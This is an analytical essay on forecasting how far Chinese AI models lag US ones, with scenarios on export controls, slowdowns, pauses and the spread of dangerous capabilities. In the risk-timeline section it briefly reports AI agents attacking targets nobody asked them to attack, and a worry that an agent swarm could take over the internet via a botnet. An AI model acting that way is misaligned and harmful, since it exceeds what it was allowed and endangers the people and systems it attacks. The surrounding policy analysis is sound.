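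According to Heim, leaks in the export controls helped both DeepSeek, which got Nvidia H800s, and Huawei, which got dies from TSMC. The AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek bought a large number of chips shortly before the controls closed that source, and that its real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the widely quoted $6 million. Anyone who assumed that each rule would work from the day it was announced would have expected too few Huawei Ascend chips in 2025 and too little from DeepSeek.

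This mistake is more about American enforcement than Chinese ability, and forecasters can also make the opposite one. Those who have come to expect leaks will overestimate Chinese models if the November 2026 rule on rented compute works.

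## How far to move a forecast of US-China competition

A forecaster who starts from the measured lag of Chinese models should hardly change the forecast because others misjudged Huawei's chip output. The measured lag already reflects the compute and skill that Chinese developers have, which an expert's guess may not. Those past errors are a better reason to widen the forecast's range than to move its central estimate. The US rule on rented compute gives more reason to move that estimate, but while its enforcement remains unclear, it adds less than a month to the lag expected at the end of 2027.

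The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the quantity, the measure and the date.
2. Start from the recent value of that measure.
3. Correct for known bias if the starting value is somebody's judgment.
4. Widen the range to match how far similar forecasts have missed.
5. Make a separate forecast for each policy outcome that matters, and weight the forecasts by probability.

This section's main example is a forecast of the average ECI lag over the last quarter of 2027. The lag averaged 6.3 months in the first eight months of 2026 and has averaged seven months since 2023. Seven months is the better starting point for the forecast, because the longer average uses more data and the 2026 figure leaves out the autumn, when Chinese developers reported delays.

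A forecast of who will win customers, or of how much work each country can do with its models, needs an estimate of compute as well as the lag. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because requests had far exceeded its forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*.

### Choosing past cases

How far to move a forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class, as past estimates of rivals' weapons show. Wohlstetter (1974) found that the United States systematically underestimated how many missiles and other delivery vehicles the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for far longer than the roughly three years of the "missile gap" scare. But *Misunderestimation* (2006), a paper on US estimates of nuclear weapons programs, found that the United States overestimated some countries'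 progress and underestimated others'.

An analysis at Good Authority, a political science site, found that British and US estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology were well over 90 percent correct. It also warns against judging intelligence agencies by famous failures. A forecaster who used Soviet missiles as the reference class would raise every forecast of Chinese strength, but would have no reason to if they used nuclear programs. Huawei's chips do resemble missiles in one respect, since outsiders can't count how many a secretive rival makes. Chinese AI models are different, because anyone can test them soon after release.

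Energy technology gives a clearer reason to start from data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checked earlier forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts were experts' estimates, and others came from four statistical methods that extend past trends over time or with growing deployment, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains. The statistical methods came closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

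US forecasts of nuclear power's cost erred in the other direction. They were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). So even within energy, a forecaster who knew only that experts tend to be wrong wouldn't know which way to correct them.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. AI models might likewise be easier to forecast than factories. But the graders gave credit for a technology that appeared anywhere in the world,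 so their scores are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast how far one country will be behind another.

Dates are much harder to forecast. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti cite, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted time span. Only 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 percent of longer ones. By that standard, a 12-month forecast has to be right to within 3.6 months. Forecasting a lag means forecasting dates, so forecasters should expect to miss it by months.

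Kott and Perconti also note that they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. SemiAnalysis failed to predict Huawei's slower-memory chip, and a review that grades only published predictions would not record such a miss.

### Weighting the chip record

When two records give different estimates of the same bias, precision weighting combines them by giving each a weight equal to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). An estimate with half the standard error therefore gets four times the weight. For two estimates b₁ and b₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂:

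combined bias = (b₁/s₁² + b₂/s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Take illustrative inputs. The chip record suggests that forecasters underestimate China by 0.7, as a signed error, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The record of AI forecasts suggests 0.4, with a standard error of 0.35. The weights are 1/0.81 = 1.23 for chips and 1/0.1225 = 8.16 for models, so the chip record gets about 13 percent of the total. The combined bias is 0.44, and an expert's forecast of a 12-month lag becomes:

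12 × e^(−0.44) ≈ 7.7 months

Adding the chip record shortens the forecast by only about a third of a month from the 8.0 months that the model record alone would have given.

The chip record gets so little weight because its error of 0.9 combines two uncertainties. The estimate of the chip bias rests on very few independent events, and the bias may not carry over to models. Errors of 0.5 and 0.75 respectively would produce the 0.9, since √(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.90. If somebody proved that the bias carried over completely, only the 0.5 would remain. The chip record would then get 33 percent of the weight, and the forecast would fall to 7.3 months.

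The calculation also treats the two records as independent, but forecasts of chips and of AI models may share errors, for example because forecasters assumed tighter enforcement of export controls in both cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. If the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weight of the chip record falls from 13 percent to 4 percent, and at a correlation of about 0.39 it reaches zero.

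The scores in the earlier tables can be used for a rough rerun of the calculation. For chips, the rerun uses the four predictions of Huawei's 2025 output by analysts and officials, which have a mean error of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Because all four concern the same event, the rerun doesn't reduce the 0.64 to account for the number of forecasts. Combining it in quadrature with 0.75, for doubt about whether the chip errors carry over to AI, gives an uncertainty of about 1.0. For models, the rerun uses the four claims with numerical scores, taking the midpoint of any range. The result for models depends on which lag counts as the outcome for the two claims, from 2023 and 2024, that China was two or three years behind.

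| Inputs | Chip record | Model record | Weight of chips | Combined bias | 12 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 0.70 ± 0.90 | 0.40 ± 0.35 | 13% | +0.44 | 7.7 |
| Scores, with the maximum lag of 14 months for early claims | 0.55 ± 1.0 | −0.07 ± 0.37 | 12% | +0.01 | 11.9 |
| Scores, with the average lag of seven months for early claims | 0.55 ± 1.0 | +0.38 ± 0.62 | 28% | +0.43 | 7.8 |

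The real scores therefore support cutting the lag by anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. Heim's forecast that China would catch up in 2025 has no numerical score, but including it would move the correction closer to zero.

The average also doesn't show that the errors changed direction after R1. Asia Society's later claim of two to three months was already too short, and a correction of 0.44 would cut its midpoint from 2.5 months to 1.6, further from the measured 6.3.

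A measured lag needs no correction for experts' bias. Applying 0.44 to the starting value of seven months would give 4.5 months, close to K3's lag of 4.4 months on the day of its release.

### When to move the middle and when to widen the range

Reviews of past forecasts find that experts are often seriously overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, according to Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. But one bad miss doesn't prove overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, explains that a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning and then loses may have judged well and been unlucky. It takes many such judgments to tell whether 70 percent was right.

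How much to widen depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by forecasting each technology's costs from earlier data alone and comparing the forecasts with what followed. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the shocks have variance K² and the forecaster estimates the steady amount from m past changes, the variance of the error after τ years is:

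K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term for the error in the estimated trend. With four past changes (m = 4), the standard deviation is 1.1K after one year and 2.3K after three. A forecast of Huawei's output three years ahead therefore needs a range about twice as wide, in logarithms, as a forecast for next year.

The lag, by contrast, has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023 instead of drifting steadily away from its starting point. If that span covers about 95 percent of the lags that past conditions could produce, the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm is 0.32. But the US government has since changed those conditions, and Farmer and Lafond note that ranges based on how well a model fits past data tend to be too narrow. Doubling the variance to allow for both gives a standard deviation of 0.45 and an 80 percent range of about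 4 to 12.5 months around a median of seven.

| Quantity | Middle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ceilings | Leave it | Allow for a way around the missing part |
| Chip volumes | Raise it only if the forecast omits stockpiles, smuggling or substitutes | At least a factor of two either way |
| Measured lag | Leave it, except for changes in policy | About 4 to 12.5 months for late 2027 |
| Chance of parity | Don't raise it because of chip surprises | Recalculate it from the wider range of the lag |

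When a forecast sets a ceiling, its wording matters more than any correction. "SMIC will not have Chinese EUV machines before 2030" could hold even if "Huawei will not reach the transistor density that EUV machines allow before 2030" fails. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip that uses it in 2030. The EUV limit has lasted a long time, which is a reason to leave the middle of such forecasts where it is, but LogicFolding is a reason to leave some probability that a ceiling is passed earlier than expected.

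A forecast of chip volume should be moved only if it omits a known source of supply. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already includes stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes, so raising it because the Commerce Department's 2025 forecast was too low would count those sources twice. The range around a volume forecast should be at least a factor of two in either direction, because analysts still disagree by that much about output in 2024.

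The choice between shifting and widening the forecast most affects the chance of near-parity, meaning an average lag of less than three months. With a median lag of seven months and a standard deviation of 0.32 in natural-log units, that chance is about 0.4 percent. Widening the standard deviation to 0.45 raises it to 3 percent. Also shortening the median by 0.44 log units would raise it to 18 percent, so a shift made without good evidence would make near-parity six times as likely as widening alone would.

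A Chinese lead needs a separate estimate, because a lag on a logarithmic scale can't fall below zero. Alibaba's Justin Lin put the chance of a Chinese lead within three to five years at 20 percent at most, which is 4 to 7 percent a year if spread evenly. US developers have built every model that led the ECI since 2023, and a Chinese lead must be less likely than a lag under three months. A 1 to 2 percent chance of a Chinese lead at the end of 2027 is consistent with all of this.

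### From "caught up" to falling behind in four months

Forecasters who follow each surprise will overcorrect, and opinion between July and November 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. On July 18, just after K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published "China has caught up in frontier AI". The report said K3 had helped cut the gap from months to weeks, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Fedasiuk also expected the shortage of compute to limit how well Chinese companies could compete abroad.

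The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on Artificial Analysis by September. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between Chinese and US models "narrow and fragile". In late November, after Z.AI's delay, the press warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

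The ECI lag changed much less, from 4.4 months on K3's release to at most 8.7 months on November 25. Much of that increase was the routine rise between Chinese records.

A simple rule guards against these swings. The forecaster first converts a release-day lag into a typical one. The six Chinese models that set ECI records in 2026 had an average lag of 5.5 months at release, while the daily average was 6.3, so the conversion adds about 0.8 months. K3's 4.4 months becomes 5.2. The forecaster then moves a third of the way from the old forecast to the new reading:

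7.0 − (7.0 − 5.2) ÷ 3 = 6.4 months

The weight of a third is a judgment. I set it below a half because K3's score alone only narrows its lag to between 2.8 and 7.1 months, and because one release is weak evidence about the end of 2027. Under the same rule, the highest possible lag in November would have moved the forecast from 6.4 months back up to 7.2. A forecaster who followed the rule would have ended close to the starting value of seven months, while the lag reported in headlines went from weeks to nine months.

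### Two questions for the end of 2027

Two uncertainties matter most for a forecast that far ahead, and both can reasonably be treated as yes-or-no questions. One is whether Chinese developers will lose access to most of the advanced compute they rented abroad before November 2026. The other is whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs, which a developer could show by describing the full pretraining of a flagship model on them. Chan told VOA that "the real benchmark going forward" would be the performance of models trained entirely on domestic chips.

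To estimate the effects, take a leading Chinese developer with 100 units of training compute, 60 from Nvidia chips in China and 40 rented abroad. Suppose reliable training on Chinese chips would add 30. The pass-through formula, with fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, then gives the change in the lag:

change in months = 12 × ln(100 ÷ new compute) ÷ ln(15)

The table applies that change to the starting value of seven months. The ranges use a standard deviation of 0.42, slightly below the overall 0.45, because the answers to the two questions are treated as known in each row.

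| Overseas computing | Chinese chips sustain long runs | Training compute | Middle forecast | 80 percent range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly open | No | 100 | 7.0 months | 4.1–12.0 | 45% |
| Mostly open | Yes | 130 | 5.8 months | 3.4–10.0 | 15% |
| Closed | No | 60 | 9.3 months | 5.4–15.9 | 24% |
| Closed | Yes | 90 | 7.5 months | 4.4–12.8 | 16% |

The weighted average is 7.4 months. Chinese chips shorten the lag by 1.8 months instead of 1.2 if the developer loses access to overseas computing, because each chip then makes up a larger share of the developer's remaining computing power.

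The probabilities here, including the 40 percent chance of closure, are judgments. Under the new rule, exporters must treat it as a warning sign if a data center fails to identify its customers, The National Law Review reports. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge license applications case by case, and the department is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Washington also reversed its H20 restriction after three months and never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

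The chance that Chinese chips sustain long training runs is 40 percent if overseas computing closes and 25 percent if it stays mostly open, since developers without Nvidia chips would try harder to make them work. DeepSeek's failed run is a reason for a low figure. But Huawei's 8,192-chip system, which a frontier run would probably depend on, was not due until the end of 2026, so nobody has tried it yet.

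Some developers may rent more than the assumed 40 percent of their compute. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of K3. A developer that rented 60 of its 100 units would fall about four months further behind if it lost them. China as a whole would lose less if a developer with more chips at home took the lead.

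The table leaves out distillation, although effective US safeguards against it could eventually add about five months to the lag, more than the answer to either question does. Uncertainty about those safeguards is one reason every row has a wide range.

### Observations that should change the forecast

The changes below are in months and apply to the average forecast of 7.4. A plus sign means a longer lag.

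| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| US officials refuse most licenses for existing overseas data centers | +0.7 |
| US officials approve most of them | −0.5 |
| A developer documents a flagship pretrained entirely on Chinese chips | −0.8 |
| Another leading developer abandons a training run on Chinese chips | +0.3 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K4 by February 2027 | −0.1 |
| Moonshot hasn't released Kimi K4 by the end of June 2027 | +0.4 |
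| Chinese developers receive a million H200s | Up to −1.2 |
| Chinese factories supply Huawei with twice as much HBM as expected for 2026 | −0.2 |

The license figures come from changing the chance of closure from 40 percent to either 80 or 10 percent. Decisions should become visible around the February 17, 2027 deadline. Malaysia may provide a second source of evidence, because its trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

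An early K4 release changes little because Moonshot would have trained the model before the license deadline, so the date would be almost no evidence of the rule's effect. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot planned to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more Blackwell chips. A late release would therefore be ambiguous too, since the delay could come from the model's size as well as from lost compute. The table accounts only for the release date. Once K4 has an ECI score, the forecaster should also add a third of the difference between the forecast and K4's own lag.

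In 2027, imports of H200s could matter several times as much as Chinese HBM production. Chinese developers had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and domestic production in 2026 brings the total to about 3.1 million. A million H200s would raise that total by about a third. They would shorten the lag by the full 1.2 months only if developers used them for research and training in the same proportion as their other chips. Doubling Chinese HBM production would add 240,000 Ascends, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, and raise the total by about 4 percent. HBM production matters more for forecasts of 2028, when Huawei may have no stockpile left.

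Forecasters shouldn't simply add these changes together, because some of the observations have the same cause. If US officials refuse most licenses in the spring and K4 then fails to appear by June, the forecaster will already have largely expected the delay because of the refusals, and should move the forecast by much less than another 0.4 months.

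## What the errors change in AI risk timelines

An AI risk timeline forecasts when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of serious harm. For each dangerous capability, two dates matter. The arrival date is when the first system anywhere has the capability, and the leading developer sets it. The spread date is when a second country or the public has it too:

spread date = arrival date + lag

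An error in estimating China's lag shifts the spread date by the same number of months. It shifts the arrival date only if it leads American developers or officials to speed up or slow down.

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That gives a rough arrival date between March and September 2027. With the average lag of seven months, Chinese developers would have the same capability between October 2027 and April 2028. A forecaster who cut the lag to 4.5 months because experts had underestimated Chinese chips would make the spread date two and a half months earlier without changing the arrival date.

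Arrival dates are usually much more uncertain than the lag. Suppose the forecast of an arrival date has a standard deviation of 24 months and the forecast of the lag has a standard deviation of 4 months. If the errors are independent, the spread date, which is the arrival date plus the lag, has a standard deviation of √(24² + 4²), or 24.3 months, so perfect knowledge of the lag would barely narrow it. The lag matters more for estimating how long defenders have to prepare and how long the leader remains the only one with the capability.

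Suppose US developers plan six extra months of safety work, and news that China is three months closer than expected makes them 20 percentage points more likely to drop the plan. This indirect effect makes the expected arrival date 1.2 months earlier (20 percent of six). The spread date becomes 4.2 months earlier, because China is also three months closer.

### How long a US developer could slow down

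Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to how fast they progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

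If US developers are delayed in reaching a capability by longer than China's lag, and China keeps its pace, China gets there first. With a seven-month lag, a one-year delay would put China five months ahead. But if US developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that losing all the benefits of copying would roughly double the lag, which would also roughly double the delay US developers could take before China caught up.

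The table shows the chance that a Chinese developer reaches the capability first. It uses the forecast for late 2027, which is a median lag of seven months with an 80 percent range of about 4 to 12.5 months. The case without copying doubles every lag.

| Extra time taken by US developers alone | China keeps its pace | China loses all benefits of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | Under 1% |
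| 6 months | 37% | 3% |
| 12 months | 88% | 37% |
| 24 months | Over 99% | 88% |

The last column is too favorable to the United States, because Chinese developers could keep copying existing models during a slowdown. But China may need longer to match a new US model than the measured lag implies, which would lower the percentages in both columns.

A mistaken correction for past errors in chip forecasts could reverse a decision about slowing down AI development. If China kept its pace, cutting the median estimate of its lag from 7 months to 4.5 would raise the chance that it catches up during a six-month delay from 37 to 74 percent.

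Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argued that Amodei's plan need not end the West's dominance because China is too far behind. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued the opposite. Alberto is probably right about a three-month delay, but Leavy's case is much stronger against a two-year delay by the United States alone.

Amodei also wants Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, remote computing and distillation. Under the pass-through formula, if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold US advantage in compute, after accounting for what China saves by catching up. A 12-month lag would require a fifteenfold advantage, and a 24-month lag would require a 225-fold one. Ending a threefold saving from distillation would eventually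 stretch the lag to about a year, but nothing in the record suggests that controls could stretch it to two.

The slowdown Anthropic had announced by the end of November was far smaller. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and Amodei said the wait could grow. If Anthropic built four such models a year and each wait held up all later work, it would lose eight weeks a year. The actual delay should be shorter, since its researchers can keep using the previous model. Under the same assumptions, a 90-day wait, the figure in the headline of NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, would halve the pace and eliminate a seven-month lag in 14 months.

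Ordinary safety rules shorten the US lead much less than a slowdown does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold US lead in compute. If that means 1 to 2 percent of US compute, the formula converts this to one to three days of lag. But rules that make developers wait can shorten the lead by up to the full length of the wait.

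### How soon dangerous skills reach the public

When a dangerous capability reaches the public depends on the skill involved and on open-weight models. For cyber skills, the measured lag of the best Chinese open-weight models in 2026 was roughly four to seven months. But companies change their minds about publishing model weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Baidu had turned to open weights after R1, while Alibaba seemed to be moving toward closed releases. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a dangerous capability could reach China long before it reached the public.

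*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a developer keeps a dangerous AI model private. Others can still get a comparable model by stealing the private one, distilling it or waiting for a competitor's release. Commey treats each group's wait as random, with a constant rate λ of gaining access per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes values for λ rather than measuring them, using 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, and 0.70 for the many defenders who lack privileged access.

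Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model L years after the US developer builds its own. The average wait falls to:

(1 − e^(−λL)) ÷ λ

The table applies this to Commey's values, treated here as covering every route except the Chinese release. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route.

| Group | No Chinese release | Release after 7 months | Release after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
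| Sophisticated adversaries | 12.6 months | 5.4 months | 3.4 months |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 5.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Opportunistic attackers | No access | 7.0 months | 4.0 months |

Misjudging the lag by three months therefore changes the estimated wait by three months for opportunistic attackers, but by only two for sophisticated ones. Some attackers will wait longer than the table shows, because running a model as large as Kimi K3 after downloading it takes far more hardware than most people have.

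A developer can also give selected defenders its model early. That gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before a comparable model becomes public. If μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, the chance of success is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)L))

If protection takes six months on average to deploy (μ = 2), the chance is 56 percent if a Chinese model comes out after seven months and 42 percent if it comes out after four. Some defenses against biological attack may take much longer because people have to develop and manufacture them. If they take two years on average, the chances fall to 20 and 13 percent. The lags measured so far cover general and cyber skills, so a forecaster shouldn't use the cyber lag for biology.

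Access to a model does not necessarily lead to harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Safeguards are weaker once a model's parameters are public. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove these safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some casual users.

### Whether a pause must include China

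US developers could pause for three months without China's agreement and with little risk of being overtaken, but for a pause of a year or more, China would have to join or fall much further behind first. According to Astral Codex Ten, Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI progress, asks for an international treaty that China would sign. Amodei wants any agreement with authoritarian governments to address the danger that one side secretly breaks it.

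China's lag behind the US gives inspectors time to catch a violation. If both countries stopped AI development and China secretly carried on at its usual pace, it would need about seven months to reach the US level. If US developers needed two months to restart, inspectors would have five months to discover the breach. With a four-month lag, they would have two months.

Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions to slow it down. The objection has some force, because Beijing would have little reason to sign an agreement that froze the present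 gap while chip controls tightened.

But Beijing seems to share some of Amodei's concerns. Chinese standards and internet authorities say AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The article also quotes China Daily, which complained that a global framework without China "is not quite global" and called for cooperation on risks neither country can manage alone. President Trump also dismissed the idea of slowing down, within a day of Amodei's essay, because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins".

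### If the decisive years come in the 2030s

Chinese chip production matters much more if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power, arrives in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period, when AI systems would rapidly build better successors, in 2027 and 2028. Chinese factories would still be far behind then. The group thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if US enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if Washington also cuts off equipment and components. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s, partly because of its large energy advantage.

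Epoch AI's projections for Huawei chips with Chinese HBM support the claim about 2027 and 2028. For 2030, the table below uses Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei. If Nvidia's output keeps growing about 2.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects for 2026 to 2028, it will reach about 435 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

The last column of the table uses the pass-through formula, assuming that catching up brings a threefold saving and that China has no other chips. It compares yearly output, so it ignores chips from earlier years.

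| Year | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | Nvidia's advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 million | 100 million | 100-fold | 15–16 months |
| 2030, optimistic | 12–18 million | 435 million | 24- to 36-fold | 9–11 months |

If both companies kept growing at the rates in the table, Huawei would match Nvidia's yearly output between 2034 and 2037. This is doubtful, because Huawei would have to roughly quadruple its output every year, and it may never reach the optimistic starting point.

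The projections therefore fit a strong Chinese position in the middle or late 2030s better than one in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project also wrote that weak enforcement could shrink the US lead to near zero by 2030. Chinese factories alone wouldn't achieve that. China would also need to smuggle, import or rent large numbers of chips, or concentrate its compute far more than the United States does.

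Errors in chip forecasts matter more over this longer period because they compound. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030, Huawei would match Nvidia in 2035 if its output grew fourfold a year, but only in 2039 if it grew threefold. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2036 has to account for that difference, while one who expects it in 2028 can almost ignore it.

### If AI speeds up AI research

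If progress speeds up, the same lag in months can mean a much larger gap in capability. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5, which came out seven months earlier. If automated research tripled the pace to 42 points a year, a seven-month lag would be about 25 points, roughly the gap between o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 19 months later.

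The 25-point figure assumes that the follower passes every level exactly seven months after the leader, so the follower must also triple its pace seven months after the leader does. The table compares this case with two others in which the follower also starts seven months behind.

| Follower's pace | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points a year | 36 points, 10 months | 64 points, 18 months |
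| Triples seven months after the leader's | 25 points, 7 months | 25 points, 7 months |
| Triples at the same time as the leader's | 8 points, 2.3 months | 8 points, 2.3 months |

The last row shows the scenario in which the follower copies the new methods. If the methods leak immediately and the follower has enough compute to use them, it stays 8 points behind, which is only 2.3 months at the faster pace.

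The arrival of reasoning models is a partial precedent, because the frontier rose by only 6 points a year without them. In June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best Chinese model with an Epoch AI score was 4.7 points and more than a year behind. By July 15, 2026, the gap had grown to 8.9 points, but Chinese developers had copied the method quickly enough to cut the lag to about seven months.

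Automated research may be harder to copy, because it takes many chips and US developers could keep their best research models private. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, said before April 2026 that "the gap is actually widening". But the AI Futures Project expects secrets to keep leaking, because strict security would slow the leader too. Many researchers would quit, for example, if their employer isolated them on a military base. In the project's scenario, China also steals finished models, and a successful theft would cut China's lag behind that model to almost zero.

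Faster AI progress would change when a capability arrives by much more than any plausible error about China. A capability 25 points above today's frontier is about 21 months away at the present pace and seven months away at triple the pace.

### Whether fear of China drives the race

Some critics think the danger from a Chinese lead is exaggerated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's case for this danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He also points out that if AI might escape human control, as Amodei warns, an American lead doesn't guarantee American control. Still, Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

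Anthropic takes the opposite view in its scenarios for 2028. It says democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

Money and nationalism may also strengthen the fear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration's containment policy partly reflected a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. The article also describes large defense contracts for the technology companies Palantir and Scale. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links Amodei's support for the US government to his fear of the Chinese Communist Party. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. These interests are reasons to check the claims about China, but they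 don't make the claims false.

Fear of China's progress can also make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. An exaggerated estimate of China's progress could also push US developers to race. The arrival date would then be earlier, and the spread date probably would be too, because Chinese developers follow the US frontier. The measured lag might not change, so a forecaster who checked only the lag would miss that dangerous systems were arriving sooner.

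The forecasting record partly supports the view that fear of China is excessive. After R1, several forecasters expected China to be closer than it turned out to be, and none of the large errors about Huawei's chips shows that a Chinese lead in models is near. But forecasters often underestimated China before R1, so the record doesn't show that the fear is always excessive.

### What to change in a timeline

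A timeline forecaster should not change the arrival date when Chinese chip output exceeds a forecast. The date should change only when there is evidence that the leading developers have changed their plans, for example by lengthening or dropping a waiting period. The spread date should reflect the full range of the lag, with separate dates for the Chinese government and the public. If the forecast puts transformative AI in the 2030s, it should also include a range for Chinese chip production.

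What to do about an uncertain lag depends on which mistake costs more.

| Decision | Cost of underestimating China | Cost of overestimating China |
|---|---|---|
| When to have defenses ready | Attackers get the model first | Money spent a few months early |
| How closely to monitor a pause | Inspectors discover a breach too late | Unnecessary inspections |
| How long to slow down alone | Loss of the lead | Less safety work than there was time for |
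| Whether to skip safety tests | A smaller lead than expected | A preventable accident |

Underestimating China is usually the worse mistake for defenses and monitoring. Overestimating it is worse when a developer skips safety tests for fear of losing the lead. For a slowdown, the worse mistake depends on whether a Chinese lead or an unsafe American system is more dangerous, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

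A planner can allow for these costs without changing the forecast. Suppose each month that defenses come too late costs five times as much as each month that they come too early. The cheapest plan on average has them ready by a date that leaves a one-in-six chance of being late:

1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 1/6

With a median lag of seven months and the range used above, that date is about 4.5 months after the capability first arrives. The lag forecast stays at seven months.
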